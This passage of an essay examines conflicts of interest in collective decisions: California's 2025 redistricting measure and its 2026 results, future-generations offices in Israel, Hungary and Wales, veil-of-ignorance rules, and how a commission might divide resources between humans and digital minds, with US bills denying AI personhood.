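Legislators had a personal stake in the new map beyond responding to Texas. Mike McGuire, who led the state Senate when it passed the map, ran in the redrawn District 1 and won. California bars its commissioners from elected office for ten years so that they can't run in districts they drew, but no such rule applied to the legislators who replaced their map.

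### What the map produced in 2026

Democrats won all five seats they had targeted. Miller (2026), in *5 races that changed the face of California’s congressional delegation*, gives the final result as 48 Democrats and four Republicans, the smallest Republican group from California since the 1930s. Before the election, the delegation had eight Republicans and one former Republican who sat as an independent. About a quarter of California's voters are registered Republicans, and the party now holds less than 8 per cent of the state's House seats.

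The map did not cause all of that. *Did California need to gerrymander?* (Miller and Lathan, 2026) reports that the national margin between the parties shifted 15 percentage points toward Democrats from 2024. The table shows Ballotpedia's figures for the 2024 presidential vote in the five targeted districts, along with a rough estimate of the effect a swing of that size would have had under the commission's map.

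| District | 2024 margin, commission's map | 2024 margin, new map | Commission's map after a 15-point swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trump by 25.0 | Harris by 12.2 | Republican by 10.0 |
| 3 | Trump by 3.8 | Harris by 10.2 | Democrat by 11.2 |
| 22 | Trump by 5.8 | Trump by 1.8 | Democrat by 9.2 |
| 41 | Trump by 5.9 | Harris by 14.3 | Democrat by 9.1 |
| 48 | Trump by 15.3 | Harris by 3.1 | Republican by 0.3 |

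On this estimate, Republicans would have lost three of the five districts even without Proposition 50. They would also have lost District 40, which Trump had carried by only 2.3 points under the commission's map and which the new map made much safer for them. Statewide, five Republicans would have survived under the old map, while four actually did. The same five would have survived any even swing between 6 and 15 points.

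That makes the map worth about one seat in 2026. The estimate could be too low, since it assumes that House races match the presidential race, and some Republican incumbents had a record of outperforming their party. But David Valadao, who had such a record in District 22, lost by more than 35 points after the new lines moved his district four points towards the Democrats. In a year like 2024, without a Democratic wave, the map would probably have been worth four or five seats. Mitchell argues that it also had a benefit not measured in seats, because safer districts for Democratic incumbents in southern California freed more than $100 million for races elsewhere.

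The Republican maps did worse than their designers had hoped. ABC News' *Who won the redistricting war?* (2026) lists 15 seats that Republicans had redrawn to win. Two days after the election, Democrats had won 11, Republicans two, and two were undecided. In Texas, Republicans took one of their five targets.

Some Democrats called the Republican maps "dummymanders", gerrymanders that spread a party's voters so thinly that it loses seats in a bad year. The first map in the 25-voter example carries this risk, because party A wins every district by a single vote. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, finds that North Carolina's new map may have been a dummymander, but that the new maps in Texas and Florida helped Republicans. Overall, Republicans won several more seats than they would have on the 2024 maps. A party can miss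 most of the seats its map targets and still gain a few, or save members who would otherwise have lost.

None of this changed who controls the House. Democrats won at least 257 seats, and a majority takes 218. But California's legislators couldn't have known that in August 2025, when Republicans had a very thin majority and a few seats seemed likely to decide control.

### Two states and one House

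A simplified example shows why a party might give up a map that it considers fair. Suppose one state has a Republican legislature and another a Democratic one, and each leaves its districts to a commission. Either party could gain five House seats by gerrymandering the state it controls. The table shows the Democrats' net gain in seats, and the Republicans' is the same number with the opposite sign.

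| | Republican state keeps its commission | Republican state gerrymanders |
|---|---|---|
| **Democratic state keeps its commission** | 0 | −5 |
| **Democratic state gerrymanders** | +5 | 0 |

The Democrats and the Republicans each end up five seats better off by gerrymandering the state they control, whatever the other party does. If both gerrymander, neither party gains seats overall. Both states lose their commissions' maps, and voters in ten seats live in districts designed to defeat the party that used to represent them.

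The gains from the maps drawn after the 2020 census had already largely cancelled out in this way. An Associated Press analysis in the Daily Herald's *Texas and California redistricting efforts could mess with rare partisan balance* found that the Republicans' 220 to 215 majority in 2024 almost exactly matched each party's share of the vote.

The example also helps explain why Newsom's offer failed. Retaliation by California would only have cancelled Texas's gain, leaving Texas no worse off than if it had held back. Even a small chance that California would fail to retaliate therefore made gerrymandering worthwhile. If Texas saw a one-in-three chance that Californians would vote no, its expected gain was a third of five seats, or about 1.7. The need for a vote protected California's commission from the state's politicians, but it also made their threat less believable.

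Real states are less evenly matched than the two in the example. PBS's *Republicans won the redistricting battle* reports that by June 2026, Republicans thought new maps in eight states could win them as many as 16 seats, while Democrats hoped for up to six from California and Utah. One likely reason is that many of the states with commissions lean Democratic. Democrats had given up the power to draw maps in places where they would otherwise have had it, while Texas had no commission to get around.

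A fair map in one state can leave the U.S. House more tilted toward one party, as it probably would if Illinois alone adopted a commission. State legislative districts don't have this problem. No other state elects members to California's Assembly, so a fair map there gives no advantage to a party that gerrymanders elsewhere. This is probably part of why Proposition 50 didn't change the state legislative maps, and it suggests that commissions will last longer where their decisions have only local effects.

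Congress could remove the temptation by requiring commissions in every state, since the Constitution lets it override state rules for House elections. The House passed a bill to do so in 2021, but it stalled in the Senate. Members who vote on any such bill will have won their seats under the existing rules.

### Virginia's attempt

Democrats in Virginia tried to follow California. After the state's commission deadlocked in 2021, the Virginia Supreme Court had approved a congressional map under which the state had six Democrats and five Republicans in the House by 2026. The Democratic legislature proposed a constitutional amendment that would let it replace that map with its own. Observers widely expected the new map to favour Democrats in 10 of the 11 districts, according to The Highland County Press' *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down redistricting amendment vote*.

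Virginia's constitution makes this slower than in California. The legislature has to approve an amendment twice, with an election for its lower house in between, before voters decide on it. Voters can therefore respond to a proposal by replacing legislators before the second vote. The legislature first approved the amendment on 31 October 2025, four days before election day and after many people had voted early.

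Voters approved the amendment on 21 April 2026 with 51.7 per cent in favour, but the state's supreme court voided the result on 8 May. According to JURIST's *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down voter-approved partisan redistricting amendment*, four of the seven justices held that the legislature's first vote on the amendment came too late because the election had already begun with early voting. The other three thought it was in time because it came before election day. The 2021 map stayed in place, and Democrats lost the chance to gain up to four seats.

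Ryan McDougle, a Republican who had challenged the amendment, said "you cannot violate the Constitution to change the Constitution", according to News From The States. The dissent shows that it wasn't obvious anyone had violated it. But a rule that forces politicians to wait for an election is most useful when they are in a hurry, as Virginia's Democrats were with the midterms a year away.

### Can a commission last?

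Proposition 50 can be read as confirming Vermeule's prediction. Reformers elsewhere had copied California's commission, but politicians set its congressional map aside once the national stakes were high enough. They kept the commission in law but took away the decision that mattered most to them. Mike Madrid, an anti-Trump Republican who opposed the measure, summed up the case for it as "Let’s undo democracy to protect democracy" and called the precedent very dangerous. Hoover's analysis also points out that both parties now know a ballot measure can replace a map mid-decade.

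The other reading is that the commission's entrenchment worked, in that its rules were harder to change than an ordinary law. In Texas and North Carolina, legislators could redraw the districts by passing a bill. In California, Newsom and his allies needed two-thirds of each chamber and then a statewide majority. To win that majority, they published the map before the vote, promised that the commission would return, and defended the plan in public for more than two months. By then California had used the commission's congressional maps in seven House elections, from 2012 to 2024.

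Polling suggests that voters hadn't turned against the commission. In August 2025 Politico and the Citrin Center at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Californians who should draw their congressional districts. Sixty-four per cent wanted to keep the commission, and 36 per cent preferred to give the job back to legislators. That November, 64 per cent voted to use the legislators' map. If the people polled were typical of those who voted, at least 28 per cent of voters wanted to keep the commission but voted to suspend its map. The two questions differed because the ballot measure was a temporary response to Texas. In 2010, 59 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to abolish the commission outright.

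Critics reply that the voters' consent meant less than it seems to. Carah Ong Whaley, whose group opposed Proposition 50, told Miller and Lathan that "party elites" had talked ordinary voters into revenge on Texas that they hadn't demanded. The legislature also offered only one alternative to the commission's map, so people who wanted a milder response couldn't vote for one. Lofgren thought the campaign gave despondent voters something they could do. Either way, politicians who need a majority of voters have to persuade them, and Virginia's Democrats only narrowly succeeded.

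The evidence fits the second reading better, with one large reservation. Entrenchment stopped California's politicians from acting alone, which is what it could reasonably be expected to do. In Arizona and Utah it worked because courts enforced the written rules, although Utah's courts took four years to restore the voters' law. But a popular vote protects a commission only when voters want something different from the politicians. Where most voters support the party that would gain, they may want the same map as the politicians.

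Returning map-drawing to California's commission in 2031 will be harder than promising to do so was. The dispute with Texas may be over by then, but the members who won seats on the new map will have had up to three elections to establish themselves. Walters (2026), in *California's congressional gerrymander worked. What happens after the next census?*, expects California to lose between three and five House seats after the 2030 census because its population has barely grown. If that happens, there will be too few districts for the commission to keep every incumbent safe, even if it wanted to, and California's rules forbid it to consider where incumbents live.

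## When the whole electorate has a stake

When legislators set district lines or their own pay, they have an interest that most of the public doesn't share, so having citizens decide instead removes most of the conflict of interest.

In other decisions, the voters are the interested party, and those on the other side have no vote. Today's voters choose how much debt to leave to people not yet born, and how much to spend on cutting emissions whose worst effects will come after today's voters have died. They also choose the conditions in which farmers keep hens. Digital minds, if some of them have claims to resources, would probably start out without a vote too. Replacing legislators with citizens may not remove this conflict, because the citizens benefit from the same low taxes and cheap eggs. Choosing the citizens by lottery doesn't help, since everyone who could be drawn stands to gain.

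### Are voters unfit to decide?

The argument against letting citizens make such decisions has four premises.

1. Nobody should decide a question in which they have a stake if a less interested decider is available.
2. When voters divide something between themselves and those without votes, every voter has a stake on the same side.
3. People with a stake tend to favour their own side.
4. The members of a citizens' commission are voters.

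If all four are true, a citizens' commission is still a judge in its own cause. The fourth is true by design, but the other three need testing.

A stake in a decision doesn't always disqualify the person making it. Vermeule traces how lawyers have extended the maxim that no one should judge their own case. It covers a judge who is a party to the case, then one who has a financial interest in it, then one whose friends or relatives do. The broadest version covers a judge whose ruling would add to the power of the courts or the government as a whole, in which that judge has only a fractional share. An interest that small is usually too minor to matter; judges hear tax cases, for example, even though they pay taxes.

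A voter's stake is also often small. If a law to protect people not yet born would cost each voter £100 a year, a citizen on a commission would lose only that amount by supporting it. A British MP who lost their seat over the same law would lose a salary of £98,599.

Even a small stake can bias a commission's decisions when every member shares it. On a commission with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the members' partisan leanings roughly cancel, and each side has a reason to catch the other's mistakes. But if all 14 members undervalue the interests of people without votes by a tenth, so does the commission. Adding members with the same bias wouldn't change that, and no member has a reason to object.

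Under the "rule of necessity", judges can hear a case despite a conflict of interest if every other judge would also be disqualified. This allows federal judges to rule on their own pay. Vermeule doubts that the rule is necessary, because judges could decline such claims and leave their colleagues to ask Congress. But people alive today can't avoid deciding how much to leave to later generations, because if they make no decision, they go on using resources, which settles the question in their favour.

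Some voters have less of a conflict of interest than others, though. A 16-year-old, unlike a 70-year-old, can expect to live into the 2080s. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the democracy organisation International IDEA, includes votes at 16 among the reforms it considers. Similarly, a vegetarian has less to lose than a farmer from a ban on cages for farm animals. Choosing decision-makers this way would reduce the conflict, but it would also mean choosing them partly for the answer they are likely to give.

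Swiss history suggests that an electorate can vote to share its power against its own interest, but that it may take a long time and some members may never agree. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections. In 1971 they voted for it by nearly the same margin. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men refused women a vote on cantonal matters until the federal court ordered it in 1990. Swiss women could also campaign and argue with their fathers and husbands at home, which animals and people not yet born can't do.

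It may be possible to speed up such a change. Averchenkova and colleagues cite experiments in which people asked to deliberate as an imagined future generation became more likely to support long-term policies. A commission could give some of its members that role. They also cite a six-country survey that found more than 75 per cent support for institutions to represent future generations. However, people who endorse a policy in a discussion or survey may be less willing to pay for it.

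Even a biased commission may be better than a more biased legislature. Legislators have the same stake as other voters, but they also face reelection within a few years. A commissioner who serves one term and can't run for office has only the voter's stake. In this respect, citizen commissioners are an improvement on legislators, though a smaller one than in redistricting, where they remove the main conflict of interest.

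The improvement makes a commission less accountable. When California's mapmakers moved South El Monte, its mayor could say that the new lines made no sense. People who don't exist yet will probably want different things from one another, and they can't complain if a commission misjudges what they will want, so it may never learn of its mistake.

### Offices that speak for the voteless

Several countries have left the decision with the legislature and appointed someone to speak for those without votes. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in March 2001. A brochure from the Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016), put online ten years after the office closed, reprints the law. A committee of three Knesset members and three academics recommended at least two candidates, and the Speaker appointed one. The post went to Shlomo Shoham, a former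 judge who had been legal adviser to a Knesset committee.

Shoham received every bill and picked out those that mattered for future generations. Committees then had to invite him to their debates and give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. A summary of his opinion went to the full Knesset with the bill. He could also demand documents from ministries and state companies, unless a minister objected on grounds such as national security.

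The right to enough time was probably his strongest power, because a delayed bill may miss its chance to pass. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, an entry in a directory of such bodies, reports that the World Future Council thought the office had an informal veto. The law's list of the commissioner's functions includes no formal veto. Shoham wrote that he could cause "uncomfortable delays" but risked antagonising everyone, so he used the power rarely and only behind the scenes.

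His clearest influence was on pensions. Israeli pension funds had run into deficit after misjudging future trends, and he sat on the steering committee that drew up a mandatory pension law. He was one of several members, so it is hard to say how much he shaped it.

The office lasted for one five-year term. *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, 2017) attributes the office's abolition to its cost and to Knesset members' feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that an outsider was deciding what was morally good and bad and "depriving us of our role".

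Hungary's parliament elected its first ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, in May 2008. He had a staff of about 40, according to the research project Converge. They investigated complaints, gave opinions on draft laws and did research, mostly on the environment. Averchenkova and colleagues say that the Israeli and Hungarian offices both had "hard" powers, including the power to suspend decisions. But in an interview with The Solutions Journal, the head of the Hungarian office said that it lacked "executive branch-type powers" and described it as a parliamentary body that advised on constitutional matters.

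Fülöp's office lost its independence in January 2012, when a reform merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office and made his post a deputy's. He resigned over the changes, according to AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*, an account from the merged office. Averchenkova and colleagues count this as a case of politicians closing a body they found too intrusive. That may be partly right, but the Library of the Hungarian Parliament's *The State Audit Office* shows that the same reform replaced the commissioners for civil rights, minorities and privacy, so it wasn't aimed at his office alone. The deputy's post still exists, and its holder can still comment on draft laws.

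A 2015 Act gave Wales a Future Generations Commissioner and requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can review a public body and make recommendations, and the body must publish a response, with reasons for any it rejects. According to Averchenkova and colleagues, a 2024 survey of similar institutions found that the commissioner's office was the only one then operating with any hard power. But someone closely involved with the office told them that the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening".

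The commissioner's best-known success was against the Welsh Government's plan to spend £1.4 billion on 22.5 kilometres of new motorway to take the M4 around Newport. The commissioner argued that the plan was incompatible with the Act and that public transport would do more for the quarter of Welsh families without a car. In 2019 the government dropped the plan, and the first minister said that the Act had been instrumental.

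This is good evidence that an advisory office can influence a large decision, since £1.4 billion would have paid for the office at its peak budget for nearly 800 years. It is weaker evidence that voters will give something up for their descendants, because dropping the road also saved present taxpayers money, and the families without cars could already vote.

The decision did not settle the matter. *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the current commissioner, Derek Walker, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" ahead of an announcement on the motorway's future. Wales had held an election that May, and a new government can reopen an earlier one's decisions.

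Britain's Animal Sentience Committee, created by the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, has a narrower job. It reports on whether ministers making a policy have had "all due regard" to the ways it might harm animals' welfare. The Act covers all vertebrates other than humans, along with octopuses, crabs, lobsters and their relatives. A minister must answer each report in Parliament within three months. But the committee has no power over what ministers decide, and a minister who weighs the suffering carefully and goes ahead anyway has complied. The environment secretary also appoints the committee's members, so the government has a say in who reviews its policies.

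None of these four bodies could permanently overrule a legislature, or take money from voters and spend it on the people the body represented. Hungary's ombudsman came closest to binding lawmakers, because he could raise constitutional objections. But NCSD's *Institutions* explains that the power to annul a law belongs to the Constitutional Court.

Courts elsewhere have used similar powers. Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life and animals, mindful of its responsibility toward future generations. In 2021 the Constitutional Court relied partly on that clause when it ruled against a climate law that left too much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030, and legislators tightened the law within months. The plaintiffs were living people, many of them young, who could argue that their own freedom was at risk.

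Written rules can also direct resources to future generations. Averchenkova and colleagues describe constitutions that limit public debt or set aside money in a fund for those generations. But present voters or their representatives have to adopt such rules, and their successors can usually amend them.

Israel's and Hungary's offices had clear legal mandates, which Averchenkova and colleagues' interviewees thought protect such offices, but each country's legislature could change the mandate. An office for future generations also cannot rely on a popular vote for protection, the way California's commission could, because the voters are the people it is meant to restrain.

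### Making deciders unsure which side they are on

If no disinterested person is available, designers can try to make interested people uncertain about who will gain. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, calls such a rule a veil rule. The name comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would be in the resulting society. Real decision-makers know who they are, so veil rules usually hide which side a decision will favour. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule instead makes people certain that they won't gain in a particular way. For example, California's ten-year ban on commissioners holding office assures them that they won't win a seat they have drawn.

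A simple example, not Vermeule's, shows how much uncertainty is needed. Suppose a law would give something to each member of one group and take something from each member of another group of the same size. A selfish decider with probability *p* of ending up in the winning group supports the law if *p* times the gain exceeds (1 − *p*) times the loss.

| Decider's chance of being a winner | Largest loss to each loser that the decider will accept |
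|---|---|
| 50% | Equal to each winner's gain |
| 75% | 3 times the gain |
| 90% | 9 times the gain |
| 99% | 99 times the gain |
| 100% | Any loss |

A selfish person with even odds of winning or losing from a law supports it only if it does more good than harm, just as an impartial person would. This restraint weakens quickly as the odds become uneven, and disappears when the person is certain to win.

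Vermeule describes four ways to create the uncertainty. A law can apply only to future conduct, so legislators can't pick out people who have already acted. It can use general terms, so it may catch their friends as well as their enemies. It can be hard to repeal, or it can take effect only after a delay.

Making a law hard to repeal restrains self-interested deciders less than it might seem to, because people care more about the near future. Suppose a decider gains 100 from a law now but expects to lose 300 from it in thirty years. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, the loss counts for only about 69 today, so the decider supports the law. Delaying the law's effect removes the immediate gain and leaves only the distant effects. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, for example, a change in congressional pay can't take effect until after a House election, so members in close races can't tell whether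 they or their rivals will receive a rise.

Veil rules work best when people could easily end up on either side of the rule they are choosing. Somebody choosing the rules of contract law may be a buyer one day and a seller the next. Healthy voters deciding on disability benefits know they could have an accident. A state could also adopt a redistricting procedure that takes effect two censuses later, since neither party knows who will control the legislature by then.

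These rules also have costs. Vermeule points out that if every law took effect ten years late, the laws in force would always come from legislators who knew nothing of the past decade. He adds that veil rules can reduce effort, as impartiality can. That may be welcome in a legislature the designers want to slow down, but not in a body that needs to act.

Uncertainty about how their descendants will fare can put people behind a partial veil of ignorance. At the Philadelphia Convention in 1787, George Mason told wealthy delegates to consider the poor, because within years chance would "distribute their posterity throughout the lowest classes of Society". That prospect gives rich parents a reason to care how a future society treats its poor, but less reason to leave that society more money, because they know they belong to the present generation. Vermeule adds that delegates from large and small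 states often pursued their short-term interests anyway.

A veil rule fails when decision-makers already know which side of a decision they will be on. Vermeule imagines a law that punishes everyone who has ever stolen. Its wording is general, but legislators who have never stolen know that its burdens "can only ever fall upon outsiders". Voters are in the same position when they decide how farmers may treat animals, because none of them will ever be subject to that treatment. This puts them in the bottom row of the table, and a delay would not change that.

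With future generations, delay can make the conflict worse. A postponed pay rise doesn't benefit the legislators who voted for it, but most of today's voters will escape a cost postponed by fifty years, and they know that when they vote. Delay can also leave it clear who will gain or lose. In an early example, the US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. Vermeule notes that when Congress passed a ban in 1807, legislators had no uncertainty about who would gain or lose. The delegates who wrote the delay in 1787 also knew that they would never be among the people traders brought over in the meantime.

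General rules are more promising for future people than for animals, provided the rules also bind present voters. A limit on public debt can apply to today's government and later ones, so voters who set it too loosely or too tightly feel some of the effects themselves. It is harder to think of a housing rule that could sensibly apply to both hens and the voters who decide how hens are kept.

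## Whether a commission could divide resources between humans and digital minds

Digital minds, unlike hens, might be able to bargain over how people treat them, and some might have stronger claims to resources than any human. Shulman and Bostrom are mainly concerned with super-beneficiaries, beings that gain far more welfare from each unit of resources than a human does. They assume that a suitably designed computer system could be conscious and that its interests could matter for its own sake. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that conscious computer systems are possible in principle and a 50 per cent chance that one will exist by 2050. The survey probably attracted people who already took the idea seriously, so experts in general may be more doubtful.

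### Where the stronger claims come from

The simplest reason digital minds could benefit more than humans from the same resources is that they could need less to stay alive. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Speed could widen the gap. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, although it would also need more hardware.

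Designers could also change what a mind enjoys. Human pleasures fade with boredom and habit, and Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. An engineered mind could be built without this imbalance. It could also have wishes that take almost no resources to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. Anyone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one wants would have to count that mind as well off, unless they exclude such odd wishes.

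Shulman and Bostrom list copying as another route, since a company could run as many copies of a program as it had hardware for. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a forum post written for Arb Research, objects that this confuses the number of minds with how efficiently each one uses resources. A trillion digital minds could have a larger total claim than ten billion humans even if none of them used resources more efficiently than a human.

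Caviola and Saad's respondents expected the number of digital minds to matter before the capacity of individual minds did. Their median estimate was that digital minds' combined capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind. Most doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity would contribute much to the total within ten years. A limit on copying would address claims based on numbers, but it wouldn't weaken the claim of a single mind that gains far more from resources than a human does.

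### Three ways to divide everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies.

| Policy | Humans' share | Super-beneficiaries' share | Shulman and Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | The best for humans |
| B | 0% | 100% | The best for total welfare |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B for total welfare, and perhaps over 90% as good as A for humans |

A simple utilitarian, who wants the largest total welfare, would choose B and let humanity die out once it stopped being useful. Shulman and Bostrom would rather make C more likely and A and B less likely. Nobody knows which moral theory is right, and C does well under very different theories.

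The claim that humans would keep 90 per cent of the benefit relies on digital minds making the world enormously richer. According to the forum post, Shulman and Bostrom don't spell out the argument. Two simple assumptions, neither of which is theirs, give very different results.

If human welfare rises by one step each time resources grow tenfold, then moving from A to C, which divides humans' resources by 10,000, lowers their welfare by four steps. For that loss to be only a tenth of human welfare under A, A must be worth 40 steps. The world's resources would then have to be 10⁴⁰ times the amount at which human welfare is zero.

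Suppose instead that welfare levels off, following the formula *r*/(*r* + 1), where *r* is humans' resources divided by the amount that gives them half the maximum welfare. Humans then reach 90 per cent of the maximum when they have nine times that amount. A 0.01 per cent share provides this once the world's resources reach 90,000 times that amount, which is a far easier target. The post adds that Bostrom had earlier suggested that a rich future might offer humans expensive new ways to live extremely well. If so, welfare might not level off for a long time.

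A small change in the shares can also be a large proportional gain for humans and a tiny proportional loss for digital minds. Raising the human share from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent doubles what humans hold, while the digital minds' share falls only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent. This seems a small concession, so humans would have every reason to keep asking for another, but it may mean that far fewer minds can be supported. If the extra resources were just enough to support 10 billion humans, they could instead support 1.2 trillion digital minds at the 120-to-1 ratio in the energy illustration.

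Bostrom and Shulman later suggested several minimum shares in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They make a case for giving each person at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, which comes to 0.001 per cent for 10 billion people, and a weaker case for letting existing humanity control a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent. The higher figure is 10,000 times the lower one, so even people who accept the general idea of policy C would leave a commission a great deal to decide.

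### A fund that copying can drain

Governments might first face the problem through a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, funded by taxes. A fund that pays out $100 trillion a year could give 10 billion humans $10,000 each. If 990 billion digital minds joined on equal terms, everyone's payment would fall to $100, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but would not be enough for a human.

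The forum post replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against those who don't need them. The table compares three rules for a case in which a human costs 120 times as much to support as a digital mind.

| Rule | Payments with 990 billion digital minds | Payments with 1,990 billion digital minds |
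|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | $100 each | $50 each |
| Payments in proportion to living costs | Human $5,479, digital mind $46 | Human $3,762, digital mind $31 |
| A tenth of the fund reserved for humans | Human $1,000, digital mind $91 | Human $1,000, digital mind $45 |

Paying by living costs helps humans a great deal, but their income still falls whenever somebody makes more digital minds. Reserving a tenth of the fund for humans protects their income from copying, but the digital minds then absorb the whole loss. Under every rule, whoever controls the growth of the digital population can change what members receive without altering the rule. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected companies to produce most of the early digital minds. Unlike gerrymandering, which rearranges existing voters, a company could create new claimants.

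Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a basic income would need limits on AI reproduction almost from the start. To test whether such limits are fair, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely regulate the machine, perhaps by limiting permits or making parents deposit enough money to support each child. If those rules would be fair to humans, similar rules could be fair to digital minds.

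### What legislatures have decided so far

Some American legislatures have begun to settle an earlier question, whether an AI system can have legal rights at all. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out legal personhood for AI, and some of the bills also declare that AI isn't conscious. Several would bar AI systems from owning property, which would prevent them from holding a share of resources in their own name.

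Four of the bills have become law. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", as reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*. North Dakota's bill became law in 2023 and Utah's in 2024. Tennessee's governor signed the fourth in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026).

Others have stalled or are still to come. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after 21 April. The bill's sponsor told HPPR that he would look for ways to bring back some of his AI proposals (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

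Ohio's bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient", according to the summary in Ohio House's *House Bill 469*, and went to a House committee. In November, WCPO's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) said the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules before January. Missouri's version would make AI systems non-sentient "for all purposes under state law", according to the summary in Missouri House's *HB 1462*. In Kentucky, Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI can't be a person or a shield from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

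Sponsors have given reasons that deserve an answer. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software, and Ohio's appealed to the doctrine that God made only humans in his image. According to AI Frontiers, the laws will probably have little immediate effect, since AI systems have no rights to lose, and mainly serve to stop judges from recognising any. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers.

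Between February and April 2026, researchers interviewed 29 experts, including philosophers, lawyers and consciousness scientists, on how society should govern digital minds. Almost all opposed legislation for now, a few had mixed views, and one supported some form of it. They generally agreed that current AI systems should not have rights, but all 27 who discussed the personhood bills had concerns about them. Some thought the bills might block useful trade between humans and AI systems, and others objected to legislators ruling on a scientific question. Many also doubted that the bills would matter much.

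The interviewees' reasons for waiting also apply to a binding commission. They feared that early rules would be hard to reverse, and believed that nobody yet knows which policies would help. The interviewees came disproportionately from AI safety research in the United States and Britain, so they may not represent legal or public opinion.

AI Frontiers proposes that a federal advisory committee, state committees, universities and think tanks start studying AI's legal status now. These bodies could only advise, and legislatures often disregard advisory redistricting commissions. A commission with binding power over resources would go much further than anything AI Frontiers or Shulman and Bostrom propose, so the design that follows is an extrapolation from the record of redistricting and pay bodies.

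### The mandate

A commission could set the shares of all resources that go to humans and to digital minds, a floor below which no individual may fall, or a formula that adjusts payments automatically. Experience with redistricting suggests giving the commission a narrow task with ranked criteria, like those in California's constitution. Experience with lawmakers' pay suggests caution about formulas. An index of digital wages could mislead, as IPSA's earnings index did during the pandemic, if employers deleted their lowest-paid minds.

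A guaranteed minimum is probably the best place to begin, because the commission can ask what a human or a digital mind needs for a decent life without deciding which of them gains more from an extra dollar. Shulman and Bostrom think that people with very different moral views could agree to prevent extremely bad digital lives, even if this left humans somewhat worse off. Washington State's pay commission may not cut the salary of anyone in office, and a similar rule could protect existing minds from cuts.

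The comparison with redistricting fails because the number of digital minds can grow. A mapmaker divides a fixed number of seats among people the census has already counted. If others could create claimants freely, a resource commission's guaranteed minimum would become unaffordable. The commission would therefore also need power over copying, or at least a rule that whoever creates a mind must first deposit the cost of supporting it. Either would give it much more power than any redistricting commission has.

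### The members

A commission of only humans could still exclude those with the most to gain. AI companies might own the digital minds or profit from their work, and would save money if the law required them to provide less. Elected officials would have a reason to favour humans, who can vote them out, over digital minds, which probably couldn't. Conflict-of-interest rules like California's could exclude politicians along with AI companies' staff, lobbyists and major shareholders. The best argument for a human-only commission is that these exclusions could make it less biased than a legislature, even if it weren't impartial.

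The best argument against using a commission for this decision is that every human has a stake in it. A human who votes to raise humanity's share from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent may be doubling what their own family will have. Every other member would share that interest, so screening out developers would remove only the conflicts specific to developers.

Digital minds could sit on the commission to represent their own side, but their makers may have chosen their values. Humans and digital minds could instead each appoint their own members, as the two major parties do for New Jersey's redistricting commissions.

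Shulman and Bostrom consider several ethical views that would allow humans to favour their own kind. If one of these views is right, a human commission that leans towards humans may be doing nothing wrong. Some theories base moral rules on what parties would agree to given their bargaining power, so humans could claim a large share of resources while they held most of the power. Under other theories, a community may put its own members first, as states do when they spend more on their own poor than on poorer foreigners.

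Shulman and Bostrom think a special privilege for humans could be defensible as a practical compromise, and compare it to protecting minorities whose support is expensive, such as elderly and disabled people. But they urge caution, because people have used similar claims to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. A justification based on social ties would also apply to some digital minds, since a person may be closer to an AI assistant than to a stranger on another continent.

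If humans are justified in favouring themselves, they may take more than an impartial count would give them. But this doesn't settle how much more, and a human commission would be deciding that for its own group. Parents may spend more on their own children than on other people's, but schools don't let them mark their own children's exams. A human-only commission is therefore easier to defend when it sets minimum allocations than when it sets shares, because generosity to humans in setting a minimum takes less from others.

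### Evidence about welfare

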